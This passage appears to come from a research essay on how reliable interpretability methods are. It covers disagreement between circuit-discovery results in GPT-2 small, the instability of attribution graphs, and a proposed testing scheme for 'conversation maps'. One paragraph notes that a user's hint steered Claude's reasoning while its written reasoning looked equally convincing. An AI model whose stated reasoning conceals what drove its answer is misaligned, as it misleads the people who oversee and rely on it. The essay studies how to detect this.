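An explanation is hard to trust if another competent analyst, using the same software on the same model, reaches a different one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how often this happens on the names task in GPT-2 small by varying the choices an analyst has to make, such as how to score connections and what to substitute for a disabled connection. Every option came from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contributed most and how large the circuit was.

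Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement was that a large circuit in the early layers was responsible (41 percent), followed by a small circuit in the late layers (28 percent). A typical pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their combined connections. Some of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size by layer alone, 27 percent of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

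This is a preprint by one author about one small, old model and one task, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But other research has found similar instability. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that ACDC, the program that removes connections one at a time, finds substantially different circuits when it processes each layer's attention heads in a different order. A gradient method gave different results when only the names in the prompts changed.

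Different circuits may be different views of the same mechanism, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) suggests, in which case two analysts could draw different diagrams and both be right. Mahale checked whether his circuits at least behaved alike and found almost no agreement beyond chance. Even if different circuits do reflect the same mechanism in other cases, a user who receives two different diagrams would need to be told that they are equivalent.

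*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports more hopeful results. Using varying settings, researchers found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small for another task. Together, these circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, or 1.4 percent. But only seven connections appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

A program could use this variation by repeating the analysis and keeping the results that recur. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) summarises a competition based on Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

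Attribution graphs avoid some of these choices, because the direct effects between features are exact once the transcoder is trained. But two transcoders trained from different random starting values may contain different features, and nobody seems to have published a systematic comparison of the graphs they produce. A comparison would have to match features by what they do, because a "Texas" feature in one transcoder may correspond to three features in another.

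### A test for conversation maps

A conversation map should help readers predict what the model will do in situations not used to make the map. Researchers have already used this idea on a smaller scale. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* mentions a 2026 study of rhyme planning by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who set two conditions that a model could fail to meet. The model has to represent the planned word before writing it, and that representation has to affect which word it writes.

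To test a whole map, testers could wait until the program has submitted the finished version, including all labels and groups, and then choose interventions, with the layers and strengths fixed in advance. A person or another language model, given only the transcript and the map, would predict how each intervention would affect the reply and other parts of the map. Some of the interventions should target features that are unimportant according to the map, because otherwise a map that exaggerates the role of every feature could pass.

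The testers would also edit the conversation. Replacing Dallas with Oakland would be a poor test, since anyone can guess without a map that the answer will be "Sacramento". Questions where the user hints at the answer are better, because the hint steered Claude's reasoning about the cosine but not its result for the square root. The written reasoning might look equally convincing in both cases, so the map would add information if the testers could use it to predict the difference. To measure how much it adds, they could ask another person or model to make the same predictions from the transcript alone.

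The choice of interventions determines what a good result means. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) makes this explicit. It scores an explanation by whether matching interventions have similar outcomes in the explanation and the model. In one of its examples, an intervention swaps each part of the model's activity with a set probability. A good score at a probability of 10 percent supports a claim about mild changes but doesn't guarantee a good score at 50 percent. Anyone reporting a score for a conversation map would likewise need to state which changes it covers.

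Next to each link, the map should show how much of the influence is unexplained, including the shares from error nodes and pruned nodes, and whether the link depends on attention that the program hasn't traced. Testers could then check whether predictions are less accurate where the unexplained share is large. If they aren't, these warnings are of little use.

The program should also be able to answer "don't know." Testers can reward this by asking for probabilities and using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better. A program that always says 50 percent scores 0.25. If it always says 90 percent but is right only 60 percent of the time, it averages 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33, which is worse. The testers would also have to report how often the program gives probabilities well away from 50 percent,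 because it could otherwise answer close to 50 percent on every hard question.

Finally, some of the test conversations should come from models in which researchers have planted a mechanism, like the small model in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark. Successful predictions show that a map is useful, but two different explanations can lead to the same predictions. Testers can also compare the map with the mechanism that was planted.
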